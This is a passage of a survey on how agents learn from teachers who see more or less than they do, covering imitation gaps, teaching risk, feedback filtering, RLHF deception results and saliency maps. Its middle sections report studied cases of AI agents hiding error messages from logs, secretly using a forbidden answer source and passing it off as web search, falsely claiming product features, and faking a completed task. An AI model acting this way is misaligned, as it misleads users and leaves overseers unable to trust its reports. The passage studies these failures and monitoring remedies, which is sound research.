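Most later work on this problem replaces the human teacher with a program. In a simulated building, for instance, an expert program can read the floor plan and compute the shortest path to a target. A student with only a camera then learns to imitate the expert. Researchers call the information that only the expert has privileged information.

Weihs and colleagues designed a task to show how badly imitation can fail when the student sees less than the expert. The student chooses among several doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which the student can find only by trial and error. One of the other doors gives 2 and the rest give −2, and the good door changes at random. The expert knows which door is good and opens it at once. With four doors, a student who imitates the expert picks one of the three uncoded doors at random and earns (2 − 2 −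 2)/3 ≈ −0.67 on average. In their experiments, students who only imitated scored −0.59, and those who combined imitation with reward in the usual ways scored −0.17. Students who learned only from reward scored 0 because they never found the code.

Even a small difference between what the expert and the student can observe may harm the student's learning. In another task, the student searched a grid for a goal and could see only a few cells around it. Weihs and colleagues paired students with experts who acted optimally on views of various sizes. The students did nearly as well as their own view allowed when the expert's view was the same size, but much worse when it was even slightly larger. The largest differences in view did not always produce the worst results.

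Their remedy, ADVISOR, has the student imitate only where imitation can work. A second policy, built on the same network, is trained only to copy the expert. The algorithm measures the distance d between the expert's choice and the copy's prediction, and gives imitation a weight of e^(−αd), where α sets how sharply the weight falls as d grows. The remaining weight goes to ordinary reinforcement learning. At the doorways, the copy would predict left with a probability of 0.7. With the distance measure that Weihs and colleagues use, the weight is then 0.7^α when the expert goes left and 0.3^α when it goes right. If α is 10, these weights are about 0.03 and practically zero, so the robot would learn from its collisions instead and could discover that probing is worthwhile. In an open room, where the copy predicts the expert correctly, the robot would continue to imitate.

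ADVISOR scored 1 on the doors task. In a more realistic test, agents searched simulated homes for an object. Those trained by pure imitation found it in 13.6% of trials, compared with 29.9% for ADVISOR and 31.6% for reward alone. ADVISOR learned faster than reward alone: after a tenth of the training, its success rate was 22.7%, compared with 11.1%. But ADVISOR can only help if the agent also has a reward to learn from, and in interactive reinforcement learning there may be none.

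Another solution is to take the extra information away from the teacher. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, did this with human demonstrators, who steered a robot arm to fit pegs into holes of matching shapes. They worked from the robot's own cameras, and in some sessions software hid the shape of the hole or added random noise to the picture. The robot always learned from recordings with the clear images. The researchers trained it on a square and a star, then tested it on those and two new shapes.

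| What the demonstrators saw | Their success | Robot: square | Robot: star | Robot: plus (new) | Robot: ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Some noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| More noise | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Shape of the hole hidden | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Demonstrators who could see the hole turned the peg to the right angle and pushed it in, while those who couldn't had to feel their way. The robot learned to feel its way too, which also worked for shapes it had not encountered before. When the noise was so heavy that the demonstrators often failed, the robot mostly failed too.

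In a computer maze, where the blindfold hid everything except the player's surroundings, blindfolded players took an average of 51.6 steps per demonstration, compared with 28.6 for players with the full view. To check whether the extra steps alone explained the blindfold's benefit, the researchers collected more demonstrations from full-view players until both groups had provided the same number of steps. The agent that learned from the full-view players still did worse on new mazes than the one that learned from the blindfolded players.

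Zisselman and colleagues support this with a bound on how far the robot's performance can fall below the best possible. One term of the bound grows with √(I/m), where m is the number of different tasks demonstrated and I measures how much the demonstrator's choices depend on information about the particular task. Hiding enough of that information to cut I by three quarters reduces this term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks, provided the demonstrator can still succeed.

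Unlike the robot in the maze with the tags, this robot could see everything its teachers could, but it had too few examples to learn how the picture of a hole should guide its hand. Still, in both experiments people taught better when they could not rely on information that was useless to the robot.

Two papers apply the same idea to experts that are programs. *RAIL* (2026) trains the expert itself so that a student with a restricted view can follow it. *Racing the Clock* (2026) compares two planners that teach a robot to search for objects, one with full information and one that has to plan room by room under uncertainty.

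Researchers can also give the student more information. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), the student combines a record of its past observations with a plan computed from the scene before it started. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why memory can help. If the learner's history contains all of the expert's private information, the bound on the imitation gap is the same as if the expert had none. Memory wouldn't help the doorway robot until it had probed at least once, because before then nothing in its history would reveal the glass.

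The gap also appears when a language model's teacher is a copy of the same model with extra information. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) finds that a teacher given the solution can set targets the student cannot reach, and can push the student towards shortcuts instead of step-by-step reasoning. In *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), the teacher answers questions about a picture from a close-up of the relevant part, while the student starts with the whole picture. Training the student to match the teacher's answers more closely cannot close the gap while the student's view stays the same, so the method trains the student to find the right close-up itself, much like teaching the doorway robot to probe.

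### Teaching risk

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, quantify the harm that missing features can do. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = ⟨w\*, φ(s)⟩, where φ(s) is the vector of features of state s and w\* is the vector of their weights, scaled to length 1. The learner receives Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a matrix that describes the learner's view of the world. In the simplest case, A keeps some features and drops the rest.

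The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy can expect to collect. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the policy's expected total reward is ⟨w\*, μ(π)⟩. The learner watches the teacher's demonstrations and looks for a policy that produces the same totals in the features it has, so that Aμ(π_L) ≈ Aμ(π_T). If it succeeds, its behaviour matches the teacher's as far as it can tell. Its true totals may still differ from the teacher's in any direction v for which Av = 0. These undetectable directions make up what mathematicians call the kernel of A. Teaching risk is the most reward that can be at stake per unit of distance in such a direction:

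ρ(A; w\*) = max ⟨w\*, v⟩ over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

It is 0 if the reward depends only on what the learner can detect, and 1 if it depends only on what the learner cannot. If the learner matches the teacher's totals to within ε, so that ‖A(μ(π_T) − μ(π_L))‖ < ε, the difference between their true rewards satisfies

|⟨w\*, μ(π_T) − μ(π_L)⟩| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w\*) · diam μ(Π).

Here diam μ(Π) is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales a vector perpendicular to its kernel.

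To prove this, Haug and colleagues divide the difference between teacher and learner into a detectable part, perpendicular to the kernel, and an undetectable part inside it. The detectable part must be shorter than ε/σ(A), or the learner would have registered a mismatch of at least ε. Since w\* has length 1, this part can change the reward by at most its own length. The undetectable part can be as long as diam μ(Π), and each unit of it can change the reward by up to ρ. Adding the two limits gives the bound. Enough demonstrations and training may bring ε close to zero, but they do not reduce ρ.

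### The best demonstration and the safer one

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a corridor of five cells, whose rewards from left to right are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Each cell is a feature weighted by its reward, and the agent must move one cell left or right at every step. When a learner's only limitation is that it lacks some features, its teaching risk is the square root of those features' share of the total squared weight. Here the squared weights add up to 1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.5.

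| Cells the learner can detect | Squared weights it misses | Teaching risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | √(2.5/2.5) = 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.5 | √(1.5/2.5) ≈ 0.77 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0.5 | √(0.5/2.5) ≈ 0.45 |
| All five | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is to head for cell 5 and then move back and forth between cells 4 and 5. With the weights scaled to length 1 and each step of delay multiplying rewards by 0.9, this policy earns 3.92 from a random starting cell. Suppose a teacher demonstrates it to a learner that can detect only the middle cell. The learner sees when the teacher passes through the middle and that the teacher doesn't come back. Heading for cell 1 and then moving between cells 1 and 2 would produce the same record but earn −3.92.

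The teacher could instead demonstrate going to the middle and then moving between cells 3 and 4, which earns only 1.32. The only other simple policy that fits the learner's record is to go to the middle and then move between cells 3 and 2, which earns −1.32. The teacher gives up the chance of earning 3.92 but reduces the worst possible loss by two thirds.

This makes the modest demonstration safer, but not better on average. If the learner chose between the two matching policies by tossing a coin, either demonstration would earn an average of zero. A teacher with good reason to think the learner would guess correctly should still demonstrate the best policy.

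The bound is almost exact when the learner detects only the middle cell. The best policy and its mirror image differ in reward by 7.85, and the bound, which is the distance between their feature expectations multiplied by the teaching risk of 1, is 8.30. Once the learner can also detect cell 5, the bound is much too high. Teaching risk falls only to 0.77, yet the learner can now copy the best policy perfectly, because no other policy visits cell 5 as much. The optimal demonstration is again the best lesson, although the learner still can't detect three of the five features.

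In larger worlds too, Haug and colleagues found that teaching risk, which limits how bad a learner's result can be, predicted the actual result poorly. They gave learners random matrices A in a 20 × 20 grid with 100 features. The learners' results varied less as teaching risk fell, but many did well even at fairly high risk, especially when later rewards counted for nearly as much as early ones. A learner then needs to know of only one good place, even a distant one.

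Teaching risk is more useful for deciding which feature to add. In each round of Haug and colleagues' algorithm, the teacher adds the available feature that lowers teaching risk the most, and the learner trains again. In the corridor, that feature would be cell 1 or cell 5. In larger grids, the algorithm clearly beat adding features at random and did almost as well as a much slower method that simulated a full round of learning for every candidate feature.

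For a robot, adding a feature may mean installing another sensor, such as one that detects glass. To calculate which sensor to install, the teacher must know both the true reward weights and the learner's matrix A. Human teachers may have a fair idea of what they want, but they cannot infer A from the robot's behaviour, so they will need some signal from the robot that a feature is missing.

### Can an agent filter out bad feedback?

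If nobody can improve the agent's view, its designers may try to make it recognise bad feedback and ignore it. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, do this by checking the teacher's ratings against a reward function that they assume to be correct. Their algorithm, REPaIR, stores the highest total reward from any episode in which the agent took a given action in a given state. They reason that an action cannot be disastrous if it was part of a very good episode. REPaIR rescales the stored rewards so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. The rescaled figure is its trust in praise for that action, and 1 minus that figure is its trust in criticism. REPaIR keeps a rating if trust is high, reverses it if trust is very low, and otherwise discards it.

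In simulation, an agent learned to put the right number of objects into two bins, with correct feedback in some states and incorrect feedback in the rest. The researchers added REPaIR to three existing algorithms and compared each with the original at ten settings for how much the algorithm trusted its teacher. When 40% of states had correct feedback, adding REPaIR to an algorithm called Policy Shaping gave better results than all ten settings of the original. REPaIR was less useful when all the feedback was correct, making one version of TAMER worse at five settings and better at three.

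A test of REPaIR on a real robot was inconclusive. The robot learned to grasp a cup, with feedback from a camera instead of a human teacher. The feedback was positive when the gripper moved closer to the cup, but it could be wrong because the gripper hid the cup from the camera in a quarter of its positions. REPaIR had the highest average score, but with only five runs of each method, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

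The simulation's feedback errors were systematic in that they occurred in particular states, but the agent could tell those states apart from the others, which the doorway robot cannot do. It is unclear what REPaIR would do at the doorways, because Kessler Faulkner and colleagues' formula for trust looks up the highest total by state and action, while their algorithm stores it by state, action and rating.

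If the robot keeps one figure for going left, that figure is 1, set when the doorway was open, so its trust in any criticism of going left is zero. When the robot hits the glass and the teacher disapproves, REPaIR turns the disapproval into praise. If the robot keeps separate figures for praise and criticism, it accepts the disapproval, because no episode in which the teacher criticised going left ended well. Its trust in the teacher's criticism of probing is only about 0.01, because episodes with probing ended with 0.9, close to the best possible. At two of the three thresholds used in the simulations, REPaIR would turn this criticism into praise. The robot would then learn to probe, but only because its reward function counted the collisions.

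Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, look for more signs of trouble. Their algorithm, LUNAA, learns from action advice. It calculates its trust in the advice separately for each state, from three indicators:

- how consistent the teacher's last ten pieces of advice in that state were
- how well the best episode that included the advised action turned out
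- how confident the teacher seemed, judging by response time and facial movements

LUNAA uses the lowest of the three as its level of trust in the advice. The lower that level, the more it relies on its own Q-values.

They tested the algorithm in a small grid with a simulated teacher who gave bad advice in just one cell. When the bad advice varied at random, consistency and past results were enough for the agent to learn faster than it did without a teacher. When the teacher always gave the same bad advice, those two indicators gave no advantage over a simpler method that gradually gives all advice less weight. Agents using either method then learned more slowly than an agent with no teacher.

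Adding the confidence indicator solved the problem in simulation when Scherf and colleagues made the teacher hesitate over nearly all the bad advice. When the simulated teacher seemed confident about half of the bad advice, the agent was again slower than with no teacher. Real people can also be confident when they are wrong. In a sorting task with 28 participants, the robot could feel the weights that mattered but the people could not, and many wrongly assumed that they should sort by colour. In the version without feedback on the results, participants took a median of 1.60 seconds to advise on which box to use, compared with 1.81 seconds for other advice.

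LUNAA would detect a problem at the doorways. Seven of the teacher's last ten pieces of advice would typically be "left", for a consistency of (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4, so the robot would often ignore the teacher and learn from its own collisions. But the advice would look more trustworthy if the hidden danger were rarer. If the left doorway were open 95% of the time, nine or ten of the last ten pieces of advice would usually be "left", for a consistency of 0.8 or 1. The best episode after going left would have earned the maximum, and the teacher, who can see the glass, would have no reason to hesitate. All three indicators would support going left, although it would earn only 0.45 on average and probing would still earn 0.9. LUNAA relies more on its own Q-values as training goes on, so the robot should eventually learn to probe, but after more collisions than necessary.

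Filters for preferences often have no reward function to check against, so they have to look for labels that do not fit the rest. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME, a leading filter designed to find random errors, with simulated teachers whose mistakes depended on what they were looking at. Some teachers, for example, were more likely to choose wrongly when two stretches of behaviour were similar. Between 10% and 40% of the labels were wrong. RIME did much worse with some of these patterns than with random errors, and methods with no filter beat it in most settings. But for a simulated walker, RIME did better with mistakes linked to the forces in the walker's joints than with random ones.

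Real labels can be further from the assumed reward than the labels in any of these simulations. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared people's preferences with the programmed reward in two datasets of a robot hand manipulating a pen. The preferences contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. Random labels would have contradicted it about 50% of the time, so people may have been judging by something the reward did not measure. If the programmed reward was right, a filter that kept the majority's labels would have discarded the correct ones.

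## When the teacher sees less than the agent

The teacher at the doorways could see glass that the robot could not, but in many tasks the agent has more information than the teacher. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought the hand was holding it and gave positive feedback.

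Here the aliasing is on the teacher's side, so the ratings themselves can be wrong, whereas the doorway robot averaged ratings that were each correct. A teacher who can't tell a real grasp from an apparent one gives both the same praise, so an agent that can tell them apart can learn to produce whichever is easier.

### Judging a run by its log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains agents on people's preferences. In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver on a user's computer and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the graphics card. The agent sees the full state, but the teacher sees only a log. The agent can keep error messages out of the log by adding a short instruction to its command.

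The teacher has to judge a run τ, the full sequence of states, from the observations o that it produced. They hold a belief B(τ | o), which gives the probability of each run in light of those observations. If G(τ) is the true total reward, or return, of a run, the teacher values the observations at

V(o) = Σ B(τ | o) · G(τ),

the return they expect under that belief. When they compare two logs, they prefer o to o′ with probability

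1 / (1 + e^(−β[V(o) − V(o′)])),

where a higher β means more consistent choices.

Suppose the driver is worth 1 and CUDA is worth 10. A failed attempt at CUDA is worth −5, or −6 if the agent hides the error. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the agent either stopped after the driver, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of 1 − 6 = −5. The teacher thinks these are equally likely, so they value the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

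| What the agent did after installing the driver | CUDA entry in the log | True return | Return the teacher expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed CUDA | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Failed and logged the error | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Failed and hid the error | None | −5 | −2 |
| Stopped | None | 1 | −2 |

The hidden failure is worse than the logged one by 1, but it looks better by 2 to the teacher. If β is 1, the teacher prefers the hidden failure 88% of the time. A teacher who could see everything would prefer it only 27% of the time.

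The standard learning algorithm assumes that the teacher saw everything, so it treats the teacher's rating of what they saw as a rating of what actually happened. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. Trying to install it and logging any error is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the teacher values it at 3.5 too. Trying and hiding any error is worth only 3, but the teacher values it at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. The agent therefore learns to hide its errors. It would log them only if the teacher thought there was more than a 5/6 chance that silence meant a hidden failure.

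### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which the teacher overvalues it, and its underestimation error is the amount by which the teacher undervalues it. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the best policy, it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the teacher. In the CUDA example, the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5. An agent can meet this definition without intending to deceive anyone, because it only has to learn which runs earn approval.

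Overjustification is the opposite failure, in which the agent does worse at its task in order to make a good impression. A policy shows it if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower than the best policy's. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

In their example, an agent has installed Python and can now stop or install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Stopping is worth 0, a successful installation 5 and a failed one −1. By default, the log records only errors, so a success leaves the same log as stopping. The agent can switch on detailed logging to show that it succeeded, but the teacher dislikes the clutter, which lowers the value of a success to 4. If the installation works half the time, installing with the default log is worth 0.5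 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2, and installing with detailed logging is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

A teacher who thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success values the default at −0.25, stopping at 0.5 and detailed logging at 1.5, so the agent learns to clutter the log. If the teacher is 90% sure that silence means success, they value stopping at 4.5, more than either attempt, so the agent learns to do nothing and take the credit. This is deceptive inflation, but it also meets the definition of overjustification, because the agent no longer produces the quiet successes that the teacher slightly undervalued. The term fits badly here, since the agent gives up nothing to justify itself.

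Making teachers more suspicious does not always solve the problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the best policy is to stop after installing the driver. A teacher who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values stopping at −4.4, although its true value is 1. The agent then learns to attempt the CUDA installation and log the result, which has a true value of −2.5, to show the teacher that it is not hiding a failure.

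In their main theorem, Lang and colleagues prove that if training produces a policy that looks best to the teacher but is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that a policy's apparent return equals its true return plus its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The trained policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return, so its overestimation error must be higher, its underestimation error lower, or both.

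The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent sees the full state, and each state always gives the teacher the same observation.
- The teacher compares runs by the formula above, and the learner has unlimited comparisons.
- The learner treats the teacher as if they had seen everything, and training finds the policy that looks best.
- The teacher's observations depend on the state of the environment, not directly on what the agent tells them.
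- The teacher's belief stays the same whatever policy the agent is following.

Real teachers are less consistent than the formula, and Lang and colleagues don't expect this to help. The teacher's fixed belief matters more. They show that, even with a poor view of the agent's behaviour, the apparent and true returns would be equal if the teacher knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its effects. In the CUDA example, a teacher who knew that the agent always tried the installation and hid its errors would take silence to mean failure and value it at −5, so hiding errors would no longer benefit the agent.

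### What a learner can recover

If designers know what the teacher saw and how they form beliefs, the learner can search for rewards that explain the teacher's choices in light of those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, this identifies the true returns up to a constant, which has no effect on which policy is best, and up to what they call the ambiguity,

ker B ∩ im Γ.

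Here B is the matrix of the teacher's beliefs and Γ is the matrix that converts rewards for states into returns for runs. The ambiguity is the set of all changes to the returns that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under each of the teacher's beliefs. No amount of data can reveal such a change, as with the undetectable directions in teaching risk.

The CUDA example has this problem. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. Both kinds of success have a return of 11. If the teacher thinks them equally likely, returns of 1 with error messages on and 21 with them off, which also average 11, would lead the teacher to make exactly the same choices. A learner that inferred those returns would train the agent to suppress error messages, even though it had modelled the teacher correctly.

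The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. Stopping after installing Python leaves the same log as going on to install NumPy quietly, but the learner can work out the return from stopping from other runs. It takes the return from installing Python and then failing at NumPy, subtracts the return from failing at NumPy alone, and adds the return from doing nothing. It can then solve for the value of the quiet installation.

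Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated teacher, in two settings each. The standard method learned a suboptimal policy in all four settings, while the method that modelled the teacher's beliefs learned the best policy in three. The ambiguity remained in both CUDA settings. The second method failed in the one with even odds, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the one with the suspicious teacher to luck. The simulated teacher followed the model exactly, and the learner was given the teacher's exact choice probabilities, so the experiment provides little evidence about real people.

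Using the method on real people would require a good model of their beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in that model cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But people reading a log don't assign a probability to every sequence of states the computer might have gone through. Lang and Forré therefore propose modelling the teacher's beliefs about a few features. If someone praises a robot hand because they think it has grasped the ball, the learner should attribute the praise to "ball grasped", whether or not the hand really grasped it.

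In Lang and Forré's version, the ambiguity disappears if the teacher's beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. If a teacher always believed that the ball was both grasped and lifted, or neither, their feedback could not show how much they valued a grasp without a lift. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal features of large AI models might stand in for a person's own features, provided a linear translation connects the two, but they have not tested this.

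### Chatbots and agents that hide their work

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping chatbots that could see a table of product features and prices, while customers had to ask about the features. During training, a larger language model played the customer. It judged one chatbot right after each conversation and another only after learning how the simulated purchase had turned out. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the two chatbots, with a requirement such as a television with 8K resolution.

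| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for an item that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable item at the lowest price. On average, customers of the chatbot trained on immediate judgements would have done better to buy nothing, yet they were just as satisfied when the conversation ended. In one example, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

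This goes beyond the model of Lang and colleagues, because the chatbot itself wrote most of the information the customer had. The study shows that real people can give high ratings to advice that harms them, but not that training on real customers' ratings would produce such advice, because a language model made the training judgements.

Agents that use software tools can hide actions as well as facts. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to answer questions with a search tool. The models also had access to a forbidden source of correct answers, and the reward took no account of whether they used it. Training raised each model's use of the source from less than 1% of the time to at least 99.7%. After training, the models passed off the result as ordinary web search in 5% to 15% of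 cases.

Li and colleagues write that such training raised deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks, but their figures for role-playing are mixed. In that task, where the user asked about an agent's hidden motive or mistake, training raised the deception rate from 88% to 93% for one model but lowered it from 81% to 77% and from 69% to 31% for the other two. An evaluator's limited view makes deception possible, but whether training increases it also depends on which behaviour is rewarded.

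Agents may also mislead people without any such training. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on everyday computer tasks with added pressure, such as a corrupted file or a conflicting order. An AI judge compared each agent's reports with the record of what it had done. The share of runs with a misleading report ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

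In one task, the agent had to forward an email with a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another created a text file with the label's filename, sent it and reported success. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task. Zhang and colleagues did not train agents on these scores, but training on them would reward faking the label.

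### Would a fuller view be enough?

The obvious remedy is to show the teacher what the agent sees. Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021) did this in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, where an agent had to find another character in a Minecraft maze. The teacher's screen showed the agent's view beside an overview that hid part of the maze. The teacher therefore saw at least as much of the maze as the agent's camera showed, but not all of it.

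The experiment compared four versions of an agent that teachers advised using the arrow keys. One followed advice for one step, another for five steps, a third for one step after a two-second delay, and the fourth only 60% of the time. Twenty-four participants taught in a maze without hazards, and 30 in one with water that ended the attempt. In both mazes, the version that often ignored advice earned the least reward and frustrated people the most.

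In an earlier study, teachers who could see the whole maze gave the agent that obeyed after a delay the worst ratings. With part of the maze hidden, teachers rated it about as highly as the agents that obeyed at once, and in the maze with water it caused the least frustration, although it took much longer to train. Srivastava and colleagues recommend a short delay to give teachers time to decide. They didn't test teachers without the agent's view, so the study can't show how much that view helped.

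Time can be the main limit even when the teacher has all the relevant information. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to check a model's answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run it on their own test cases.

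RLHF barely changed how often the small models in this study were right, but it made their mistakes harder to catch. With one reward model, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers about the passages, up from 41.0% before training. For programs, the figure rose by 18.3 percentage points. People in a pilot wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. It learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests people tended to try. Training can fail to remove an error because people have no time to look for it, as well as because the error never reaches the log.

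The teacher's limited view is a bigger problem when an agent works for hours, and *Transect* (2026) describes a growing burden on the people who evaluate such agents. Another AI system can read the record instead, but it can miss things too. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested AI judges on screenshots and action logs from computer tasks. Harmful side effects were the hardest for all the main judges to identify, out of the types of failure it covered. A judge could confirm that the requested file existed but overlook the action that made the run unacceptable.

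Li and colleagues also added a monitor, a language model that reads the agent's whole run and reports any deception. They started with agents that had already learned to cheat. With a monitor that did not learn, the three models still used the forbidden source between 25% and 97% of the time. When the monitor trained alongside the agent, use of the source fell to zero, and the agents answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without it. The monitor had to quote its evidence, and a separate model checked the quotation before the agent lost any reward. The method worked even when the monitor was a smaller model than the agent.

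A teacher may need only the part of the record that bears on their judgment. In the study by Liang and colleagues, shoppers never saw the full product table, but their average rating of the misleading chatbot fell from 3.74 to 2.65 once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement. For cases where nobody can wait for the outcome, Lang and colleagues suggest letting the teacher ask the agent about whatever affects the reward. The answer would help only if someone translated the agent's internal description into terms the teacher uses and the teacher had a reason to believe it.

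## Explaining a single decision

Suppose a teacher watches the robot vacuum stop at the dark rug, turn, and take the long way round to some dirt on the other side, and wants to know why it didn't go straight across. Researchers have several ways to answer, which differ in what information they take from the agent and how much a designer must supply beforehand. The answer has to be in terms the teacher understands, and it has to be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually drove the agent's choice. A teacher who believes a plausible but unfaithful explanation may try to correct a fault that the agent doesn't have.

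### Blurring the picture

A saliency map highlights the parts of an agent's input image that most influence its output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. Their method blurs one small spot at a time, runs the agent's network again and measures how much the output changes.

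Let Iₜ be the image at time t, A(Iₜ) a blurred copy of it, and M(i, j) a mask that is strongest at pixel (i, j) and fades with distance. The image with one blurred spot is

Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(Iₜ) ⊙ M(i, j),

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The policy network computes a raw score for each action, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. If π_u is the list of raw scores, the saliency of the spot is

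S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I₁:ₜ) − π_u(I′₁:ₜ)‖²,

where I₁:ₜ is the sequence of images so far and I′₁:ₜ is the same sequence with the spot blurred in the latest image. Greydanus and colleagues calculate this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs of the network for an image of 80 × 80 pixels. They make a second map in the same way from the agent's value estimate.

Suppose the robot has a camera and scores crossing the rug at 1 and going round it at 3. Blurring a spot on the rug's edge changes both scores to 2, so the saliency there is ½(1² + 1²) = 1. Blurring a table leg changes the first score to 1.1 and doesn't change the second, so the saliency there is 0.005. The map therefore highlights the rug's edge, and the teacher learns that the rug affects the decision. The map does not show whether the robot takes the rug for a drop, an obstacle or something too delicate to drive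 on.

Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because covering part of the image with a grey square adds edges and colour that the network may mistake for an object. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares their method with three others, including one that covers patches of the image and one that uses random masks. One weakness of blurring is that it leaves evenly coloured areas unchanged, so on a large, plain black rug, the map would highlight the edges and leave the middle dark.

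The formula can also assign saliency to a spot that has no effect on behaviour. If blurring a spot raised both of the robot's scores by 1, the spot's saliency would be 1, the same as the rug's edge. But the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so the robot would still go round 88% of the time, whereas blurring the rug's edge would lower that to 50%.

The best evidence for these maps comes from a test in which the researchers knew the right answer. Greydanus and colleagues added a few "hint" pixels to the top of the screen in three games and trained agents to imitate an expert player. The hints revealed the expert's move to some agents and were random for others. Both kinds of agent played at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them, because only the agents with useful hints responded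 strongly to those pixels.

The maps also changed how Greydanus and colleagues explained the behavior of an agent that played Pong, a simple form of table tennis. The agent often won with a shot that its opponent could not return. They first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the map showed that, as the ball approached, the agent's output depended on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned an exact series of moves that worked because the game was fully predictable. This interpretation is reasonable, but they did not test it by making the game less predictable.

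### Testing what people read into saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers seldom run such checks. In 90 papers, they identified 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of an agent's behaviour, beyond describing what it focused on. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

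Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations in versions of Atari games whose state they could edit. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight it, which suggests that the agents have learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when all the bricks are moved sideways. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original highlighting.

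Their other two tests used Amidar, in which the player covers a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. The maps highlighted the on-screen score, so the agent might have been using it to track its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. The agent earned less reward, by varying amounts, so the score did affect its play. But the saliency of the score hardly changed, and the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27. A teacher could have learned from the map that the score mattered, but not how much or in what way.

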